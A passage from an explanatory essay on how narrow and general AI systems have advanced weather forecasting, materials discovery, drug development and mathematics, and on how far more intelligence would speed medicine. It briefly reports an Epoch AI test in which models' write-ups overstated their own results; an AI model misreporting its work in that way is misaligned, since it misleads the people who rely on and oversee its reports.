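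GraphCast's forecasts blur when the outcome is uncertain, because its training penalised the square of each error. If a storm might go north or south, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a blend of the two. Forecasters need to see both possibilities, so they run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. DeepMind's GenCast, from 2024, generates ensembles by starting from random noise and gradually turning it into plausible weather. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

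ECMWF now runs its own AI models every day. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) began issuing single forecasts in February 2025 and ensembles of 51 forecasts that July. As ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains, the ensemble model adds random noise inside the network to make each forecast different, and training uses two forecasts at a time. If the two forecasts are x₁ and x₂ and the real value turns out to be y, the penalty is roughly:

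½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C. Two forecasts of 22°C are each wrong by 2 degrees and get a penalty of 2. Forecasts of 18°C and 22°C are also each wrong by 2 degrees, but the 4-degree gap between them cancels the penalty. Over many forecasts, the model gets the lowest penalty when the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

ECMWF reports that both versions of AIFS beat the physics models on most measures, and that the ensemble is up to 20% better for some variables, including surface temperature. It also reports that the ensemble produces forecasts more than 10 times faster than the physics system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. A 2026 upgrade added snow cover and ocean waves, and ECMWF found that the new wave forecasts for several days ahead were substantially better than the physics model's.

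ECMWF still runs its physics models, and would have to even if it preferred AI for every forecast, because AIFS needs an accurate picture of the current atmosphere to start from, which the physics system produces from satellite and ground observations. AIFS also uses a coarser grid, with cells about 31 km across, compared with 9 km for the physics system. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours. ECMWF compared sample forecasts from its AI and physics ensembles and found that both underestimated the peak, the AI ensemble apparently by more. The coarser grid is a likely reason. Another may be that extreme storms are rare, so the model has few to learn from.

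### New materials

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. It identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable, compared with roughly 48,000 previously known stable crystals. If all of these were usable materials, GNoME would have done more for chemistry than AlphaFold did for biology.

GNoME is a neural network that predicts a crystal's energy from its atoms and the connections between them. A crystal counts as stable if breaking up into other compounds would not lower its energy. DeepMind first trained the network on energies from the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties, then retrained it in repeated rounds. In each round, software proposed new crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and GNoME selected the promising candidates. A slower quantum-mechanical simulation then calculated their energies,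 which DeepMind added to the training data. By the end, more than 80% of the candidates that GNoME selected by structure proved stable in the simulation, up from less than 6% at the start.

Laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right. It is weaker evidence that the rest are valuable, because chemists made those 736 without GNoME's help. In 2024, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the stable crystals and found little evidence that any were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

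The dispute is partly about what counts as new. The simulation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a fixed place for every atom. In real crystals, similar elements often occupy each other's places at random, so a list of predictions can include several ordered versions of one disordered material that chemists already know. The same problem affected A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that chose its targets using data from the Materials Project and GNoME. Its builders reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

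DeepMind built GNoME to find crystals that are stable in simulations, and it did this very well. Chemists still need laboratory work to learn whether they can make a given crystal and whether it would improve a battery or a solar panel. GNoME gives them a long list of candidates but only limited help in choosing among them.

### Rentosertib and other AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used two AI systems in developing it, as American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* describes. PandaOmics ranked proteins that a drug might act on, using data on gene activity in diseased tissue and evidence from scientific papers. It identified TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had targeted for this disease. Chemistry42 then generated molecules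 that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested them.

A drug has to pass three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests its effectiveness in a larger group. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*. Several patients suffered liver injury that needed monitoring.

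A rise in lung capacity is encouraging because the disease normally reduces it. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico went straight to Phase 3 in China without the larger Phase 2b trial that companies often run first. Skipping that trial saves time but leaves more uncertainty for Phase 3 to resolve.

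Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) calls the design "surprisingly traditional". Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, says the company's fastest programmes took 9–18 months to go from nothing to a molecule ready for development, but that development then moves at the usual speed.

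One drug can't show whether AI improves the odds of success in general. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the results of AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded (88%), well above the industry's historical average. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Bilodeau was still looking to a few closely watched drugs for an answer in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (July 2026).

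If the pattern holds, it would make sense. Chemists have large datasets on which molecules are toxic or dissolve poorly, so AI can learn to avoid the faults that cause many drugs to fail in Phase 1. Drugs often fail in Phase 2 because blocking the chosen protein doesn't help patients. Predicting whether it will help requires knowing what causes the disease, and the causes of many diseases are unknown.

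### Where narrow AI works, and where it doesn't yet

The four cases differ most in how easily people can check the results:

| Field | Training data | Measure of success | How people check a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Over 100,000 solved structures and billions of sequences | Distance from the experimental structure | Compare it with structures that laboratories have already solved |
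| Weather | Decades of global weather | Difference from the real weather | Wait up to 15 days |
| Materials | Computed energies of known crystals | Stability in a simulation; usefulness has no single measure | Hours of computing for stability, laboratory work for the rest |
| Drugs | Gene activity, scientific papers and known molecules | Whether patients get better | Years of trials |

Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* argues that narrow AI suits problems that hold back a whole field, have a huge number of possible answers, and have enough data to train a model. Materials and drugs fit that description reasonably well, so it can't fully explain why AlphaFold and the weather models have done better. The missing condition is that predictions can be checked quickly and easily. A weather model's developers can score millions of past forecasts in an afternoon, whereas Insilico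 will have to treat 320 people for a year to get one answer about rentosertib.

Public institutions created most of these conditions, often decades before the AI systems existed. Scientific journals have required researchers to deposit their protein structures in the Protein Data Bank since the 1990s. Replacing its 130,000 unique structures, at $100,000 each, would cost at least $13 billion. CASP supplied an agreed test that no team could train on, and ECMWF supplied ERA5. If this pattern holds generally, the next AlphaFold may depend less on a better algorithm than on someone paying for years of careful measurement. A tool-only world could fund such measurement deliberately, for example through the national programme of AI for science that Aguirre proposes.

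Money would help less in fields where the problem is hard to define or the answers are hard to test. Mohnen and Gans point out that even within protein science, nobody has stated the problem of how proteins move, or how they bind to other molecules, as clearly as the problem of their static shape. Psychiatrists diagnose depression mainly from what patients say and do, and have no blood test they could use to check a model's diagnosis. Economists can't rerun a country's history with a different tax policy. A climate forecast for 2080 has a clear measure of success, but nobody can check it for more than fifty years, and the historical record includes no period as warm as the one it describes.

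These differences could also distort science. If AI makes some problems much easier than others, researchers may drift towards those problems regardless of their importance. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not rule this out for AlphaFold. But AI could fairly easily be made more useful for some of the problems it now helps with less. Drug companies hold unpublished results from many experiments, including failures, and a model could learn from them as soon as the companies agreed to share them.

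## Did the AI breakthroughs of 2026 depend on general-purpose systems?

AlphaFold and the weather models are narrow, but the most surprising scientific results of 2026 came from general-purpose language models. In the second half of the year, these models solved problems in mathematics and computer science that specialists had worked on for decades. A world that allowed only narrow AI would not have these models, so their results are the best evidence against relying on narrow tools. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the work needed a general system, whether the system acted on its own, and what people contributed.

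The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. AI solved some alone, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance.

Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If AI had mostly found counterexamples, a narrow search program might have done as well.

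### What the models proved

The spacing of prime numbers depends on where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that this rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, whereas mathematicians could previously rule them out only in a thin, narrowing sliver. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

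Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running the proof's 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and checking the main theorems with an independently written program. Neither found an error.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It compares two quantities calculated from an n × n grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some terms where the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, and the conjecture is that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's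 proof shows that the permanent needs at least this many additions and multiplications, for some constant c:

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k · log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n for any fixed k, no polynomial number of steps is enough. The result is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find.

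AI also overturned two assumptions about how fast algorithms can be. Standard methods take about n² steps to check whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero (3SUM), and about n³ steps to find the shortest route between every pair of n places (APSP). Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used this to argue that other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny, since for a billion numbers n^1.9992 is about 1.6% smaller than n².

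Later in October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open.

### What people contributed

The 6 October release covered 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven.

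People had little to do during those three hours, but they had stated the problems and developed the methods that the model used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. That trick, and two papers that rely on it, appeared in the model's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered extremely different. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on the others. OpenAI's 7/8 result on the zeta function also took more than the standard procedure.

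People did more to guide the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis than they had in an earlier attempt, which involved very little guidance. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in the earlier attempt, Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and to believe in itself. Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. It did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

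The successful attempt took about six weeks and started from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October. In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The second attempt also had OpenAI's result to build on, and perhaps a stronger model, so human direction may not have made the difference.

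Mathematicians had a smaller role in some of the other proofs. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an Anthropic research model discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, while staff helped with the presentation. An internal Anthropic model also produced the 3SUM and shortest-paths proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

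Researchers outside the AI companies have had similar help from a model that anyone can pay to use. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster guaranteed way to connect all the points in a network at the lowest total cost, which had been an open problem for decades. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify and clarify the argument.

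Credit is harder to assign when a model builds on unfinished or little-known human work. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), the committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the research the proof rests on. A sharper dispute concerned OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, people had found a promising method before the model used it to complete the proof.

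### The search for a CRISPR-like system

The clearest case of large-scale autonomy comes from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

That search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. If each agent had needed approval once an hour, someone would have had to make almost 20,000 decisions in less than a day. People could still have approved the overall plan and checked the candidates at the end.

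How far the 2026 breakthroughs depended on general-purpose systems is disputed. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, September 2026), Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

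If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence that science needs autonomous agents. It would also be easier to reproduce in a tool-only world, because people who know what to look for can direct a smaller search. Biologists already use specialised software to search genomes, so this is the one major result here that narrow tools might plausibly have found.

### Which limits would have allowed these results

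A general model was involved in every case, so a "narrow AI only" rule would have prohibited all the systems as built. If the only rule were "no superintelligence", all the results could have gone ahead, since none of the models is superintelligent. The middle option, general tools under human direction, is harder to apply:

| Result | Work the AI did | Human contribution | Possible with human-directed general tools? |
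|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Much of the proof, over six weeks | Direction and the starting ideas | Yes |
| Most of OpenAI's 372 results | About three hours' work from one prompt | Problems and existing methods | Yes, if people needn't approve each step |
| VP ≠ VNP | Proof, paper and Lean version | Help with presentation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Yang–Mills existence | Proof | Earlier work on the theory | Probably |
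| 3SUM and shortest paths | Original proof | Simpler, stronger version | Yes |
| Cheapest network | Main ideas | Verification and clearer writing | Yes |
| CRISPR-like system | 21-hour search by 950 agents | Disputed | Perhaps, with a smaller or more closely guided search |

Much depends on whether three hours of unsupervised reasoning counts as autonomy. A model that tries one approach to a proof, drops it and starts another is choosing a sequence of actions without human approval, which makes it an agent in the sense used here. But under Aguirre's test of autonomy, only actions with real-world relevance count, and a failed proof on an isolated computer affects nobody. A model used this way is close to Karnofsky's original idea of a tool.

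A rule that people must approve every step would have slowed the work far more. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, translated the proof into Lean in 11 days. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way, so a person reviewing them day and night would have had 32 seconds for each. The review would have added little, because Lean checks each step more reliably than a tired person can. In mathematics, at least, people can choose the problem and control what happens to the answer without supervising every step in between.

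Aguirre's cap on computation could be a greater obstacle than his limits on autonomy. The cap would have ruled out any internal model trained with more computation than it allowed, even if people directed the model closely.

### Where general models fell short

Human methods still led in some areas. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit, but between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that these searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

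Epoch AI, a research group, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to devise an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

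In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

One reason for the difference may be that Lean can check whether a proof works, whereas testing a new training method takes expensive experiments whose results can be misleading. Another may be that the models in Epoch AI's main test were weaker than those that produced the autumn's proofs. General models fell short of human invention on both the elliptic curves and the Epoch AI test, but neither case is evidence that narrow AI is better than general AI.

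Specialised systems have had some success in mathematics. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving agent that solved nine open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the agent uses language models to propose strategies and Lean to check them, so it is a specialised product with a general component.

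General models can also improve narrow ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that, in just under four weeks, Claude sped up more than 30 specialised models for predicting and designing biological molecules by a factor of about four on average. Under a "narrow AI only" rule, human engineers would have to do this work, and many laboratories would wait longer for cheaper tools.

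### Are narrow tools enough?

The results of 2026 make it hard to argue that today's narrow tools are enough to advance knowledge. None of the major proofs came from a system trained only on mathematics. Supporters of narrow AI could reply that such a system might work if someone built it. Sauer's example shows that a successful prover needs to connect distant areas of mathematics, but it may not need to know how to persuade people or write computer viruses. However, nobody has shown how much general training a developer could remove before the model lost its mathematical ability.

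So far, the loss to a world without these proofs would be mainly intellectual. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects mathematicians to find some once they understand the new ideas.

Understanding the proofs will take time. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary prose. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to it still takes 13 of the necessary steps as given. Experts unpacked the 7/8 result within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

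The claim that general tools are enough under human direction holds up much better. People could have obtained nearly all the mathematics by choosing a problem, letting a model work on it in isolation and checking the answer. In a message that Aaronson (2026) posted on *Shtetl-Optimized*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz imagines a mathematical world that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement".

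The VP ≠ VNP proof suggests that human direction may not keep improving the results. If models soon do better without mathematicians' ideas, a tool-only world would have to keep people in charge for safety and understanding, and accept slower discovery.

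## Where would more intelligence speed up medicine and science, and where would it not?

A mathematician needs little besides ideas and a way to check them. A biologist also has to wait for cells to grow, and a drug company has to wait for patients to recover or get worse. Stopping short of superintelligence would slow these fields only to the extent that their delays come from a shortage of good thinking.

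In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei borrows an idea from economics to estimate this. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. Economists call the benefit of one more pilot the marginal return. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can hold up even a brilliant researcher:

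- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that far more computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
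- Human institutions impose limits, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For example, a clever enough researcher might invent a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He describes this AI as millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. A tool-only world would not have such a system, because it is close to the minimum that Aguirre describes as superintelligence. Amodei also stresses that he means a "virtual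 biologist" that designs the experiments, directs the laboratory and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data.

Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent could make them at least 10 times as frequent, because the same few people often make several of them and because many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. That delay is some evidence for his view, although part of it may have been due to a lack of other tools, such as cheap DNA sequencing.

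In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty doubts that biologists could make full use of such an AI today. McCarty notes that nobody can reliably predict, without an experiment, whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its genes have no known function. Experiments are also slow. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

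McCarty's remedies are mostly practical. One is to replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. Another is to make synthetic DNA cheaper, since its price has not fallen since 2020. A world with narrow AI and no superintelligence could fund both.

A broader doubt is that missing data and social obstacles might leave better-than-human intelligence with very little to add. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this concern, though he doesn't think either fully believes it. Amodei finds that extreme as implausible as instant transformation.

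### What faster discovery would do for a drug

Computer engineers have a formula for bottlenecks, known as Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. When one part of a process gets faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the overall speedup S approaches 1/(1 − p). If the improved part took half the original time, making it infinitely fast would only double the speed of the whole process.

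Drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to get from idea to pharmacy, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years. If a drug takes 2 years for discovery and laboratory work and 10 for trials and approval, the first stage is a sixth of the total. Making that stage instant would give an overall speedup of S = 1/(1 − 1/6) = 1.2, and the drug would arrive after 10 years instead of 12.

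Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), gives a shorter figure of 7 to 8 years for trials and approval. The table shows how long the same 12-year drug would take under each assumption:

| Change | Trials and approval take 10 years | Trials and approval take 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 12 years |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 10.2 years | About 8 years |
| Instant discovery | 10 years | 7.5 years |
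| Trials and approval 10 times faster | 3 years | About 5.3 years |

Anthropic has already promised a model that could help researchers design drugs 10 times faster. If a model can do that, a superintelligence that found the molecule instantly would bring the drug forward by only about 10 more weeks in one case and about five months in the other.

Raising the success rate has a different effect. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47% of drugs got through Phase 1, 28% of the remainder got through Phase 2, and 55% of those got through Phase 3. Regulators eventually approved 92% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying these gives the overall rate:

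0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

Of 100 drugs that enter trials, about 7 reach patients. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 from 28% to 56%, about 13 would. Each would still take 12 years, and companies would have to run twice as many Phase 3 trials. Instant discovery would get the usual 7 to patients two years sooner, but it wouldn't increase the number that succeed.

A better success rate in Phase 1 would help less. IQVIA (2026) reports a 75% Phase 1 success rate for AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three years. If every drug matched that rate and nothing else changed, between 10 and 11 in 100 would reach patients. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of drugs, and Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs fail there about as often as other drugs.

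History also suggests that better laboratory tools don't automatically make medicines cheaper. McCarty notes that the price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Yet the cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, according to OpenAI.

### Could a superintelligence remove the bottlenecks?

The calculation so far treats the length of trials as fixed. One reader of Asimov Press objected that the slowness of today's trials has little bearing on a world that makes a century of progress in a decade. As the table shows, trials that ran 10 times faster would cut the 12 years to about 3 or 5. The case for superintelligence in medicine therefore depends much more on shortening trials than on finding molecules.

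Amodei's main reason for optimism is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. To detect a difference δ between treatment and placebo when patients' results have a standard deviation of σ, a common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

A trial needs about 256 patients per group to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, but only 64 to detect an effect twice as large. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which won approval in nine months. But infections were so common in 2020 that researchers could count enough cases within months, which they can't do for a disease that develops over decades.

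In a later interview, Amodei speculated that better drugs could bring trials down to a year. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis. Researchers can test drugs for this bone disease on rats, whose responses predict the human response unusually well, and 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

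The example is good evidence that a high success rate is not enough to attract investment. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because a smaller trial could show the benefit of a drug that prevented nearly every fracture. Researchers would still need time to look for side effects that appear after years of use.

Teslo and Amodei agree that trials could save time by measuring something that changes early and reliably predicts the final outcome, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers, where US regulators usually accept such early measures, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. AI could help find new measures, but researchers can only confirm that a measure predicts the outcome by following patients until the outcome occurs. Getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, which Teslo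 blames on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

Simulation could in principle save much more time. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes "virtual patients" and models of cells that would let scientists study ageing without waiting for people to age. Amodei's more modest list for the near future includes predicting whether a drug is toxic, choosing doses, and using data in place of some of the patients in a trial's comparison group.

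Whether a simulation can replace a trial depends on what researchers already know. In their Petrie-Flom essay, the lawyer Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue that for a close copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory comparison with the original may make a new trial of effectiveness unnecessary. They say a drug based on an untested theory of Alzheimer's needs a real trial, even if a model predicts with high confidence that it will work.

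Biologists also lack the data to build a virtual patient. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) explains that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a tumour sample shows only one moment in a tumour that keeps changing. Nobody has equations for the body equivalent to those meteorologists have for the atmosphere. Reis-Filho and Chang argue that whole-body and clinical biology have nothing like the Protein Data Bank that AlphaFold learned from, and each answer takes years to get. A superintelligence might invent better ways to collect the data, but at least one generation of patients would probably have to live through the diseases before it had what it needed.

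Automated laboratories could collect some of that data faster. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a science hub in Shanghai that combines AI drug design, chemical synthesis, and cell and animal studies at one site. Full automation is harder. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its experiments. A more capable AI with good sensors might have noticed the problem in a day, but it would still have had to wait for the cells to grow.

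The evidence suggests that trials could be much shorter, but much of the saving doesn't require superintelligence. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* presents policy, rather than technology, as probably the strongest way to lower trial costs. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that patients there receive their first doses about twice as quickly as in the US.

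Amodei could still be right despite Amdahl's law, because the law applies to one project whose steps follow in order, and thousands of projects can run side by side. Millions of AI biologists might test far more ideas at once and make a century's worth of discoveries, even if each medicine still took several years to prove. A tool-only world would have fewer minds to direct that work, and this is probably where it would lose the most.

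### When cures wait on money and politics

After a treatment is invented, it still has to be manufactured and delivered. OpenAI credits vaccines against 14 diseases with saving 154 million lives in 50 years, but that took factories, refrigerators and health workers as well as science. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, because invention alone does not solve corruption, weak institutions or distrust of treatments.

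*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) makes this objection in general terms. Poverty and climate change persist partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would need to be effective, affordable, quick and morally acceptable to everyone. Enthusiasts rarely explain how a superintelligence would find one, and none may exist. The paper also questions whether anyone knows how to build superintelligence. That doubt is less convincing given the progress of 2026, but the argument about coordination doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

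But invention can sometimes make a political problem easier. A malaria vaccine given only once would be much simpler to deliver than a drug people must take for every infection. Cheap clean energy would reduce the sacrifice climate policy requires. Economic planning is a harder case. Amodei doubts that an AI could run an economy from the centre, though the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has suggested to him that companies such as Walmart may already understand consumers better than any decentralised process does.

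### Which benefits could tools deliver?

Cancer gives some idea of how long the delay that Aguirre accepts might be. Amodei hopes cancer deaths will fall by 95% or more within about 10 years, and notes that death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year. At that pace they would halve in 34 years, but a 95% fall would take about 148 years, or about 73 if tools doubled the pace to 4% a year.

His most ambitious promise is a human lifespan of 150 years. He admits that people might not be able to tell within the decade whether it had come true.

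The table sorts the main promises, assuming that a tool-only world still has general models and that people direct them. The boundaries are uncertain, especially for diseases whose causes nobody understands.

| Promised benefit | Prospect with tools | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of most infectious diseases | Within reach | Vaccines already work against many of them; delivery is often the obstacle |
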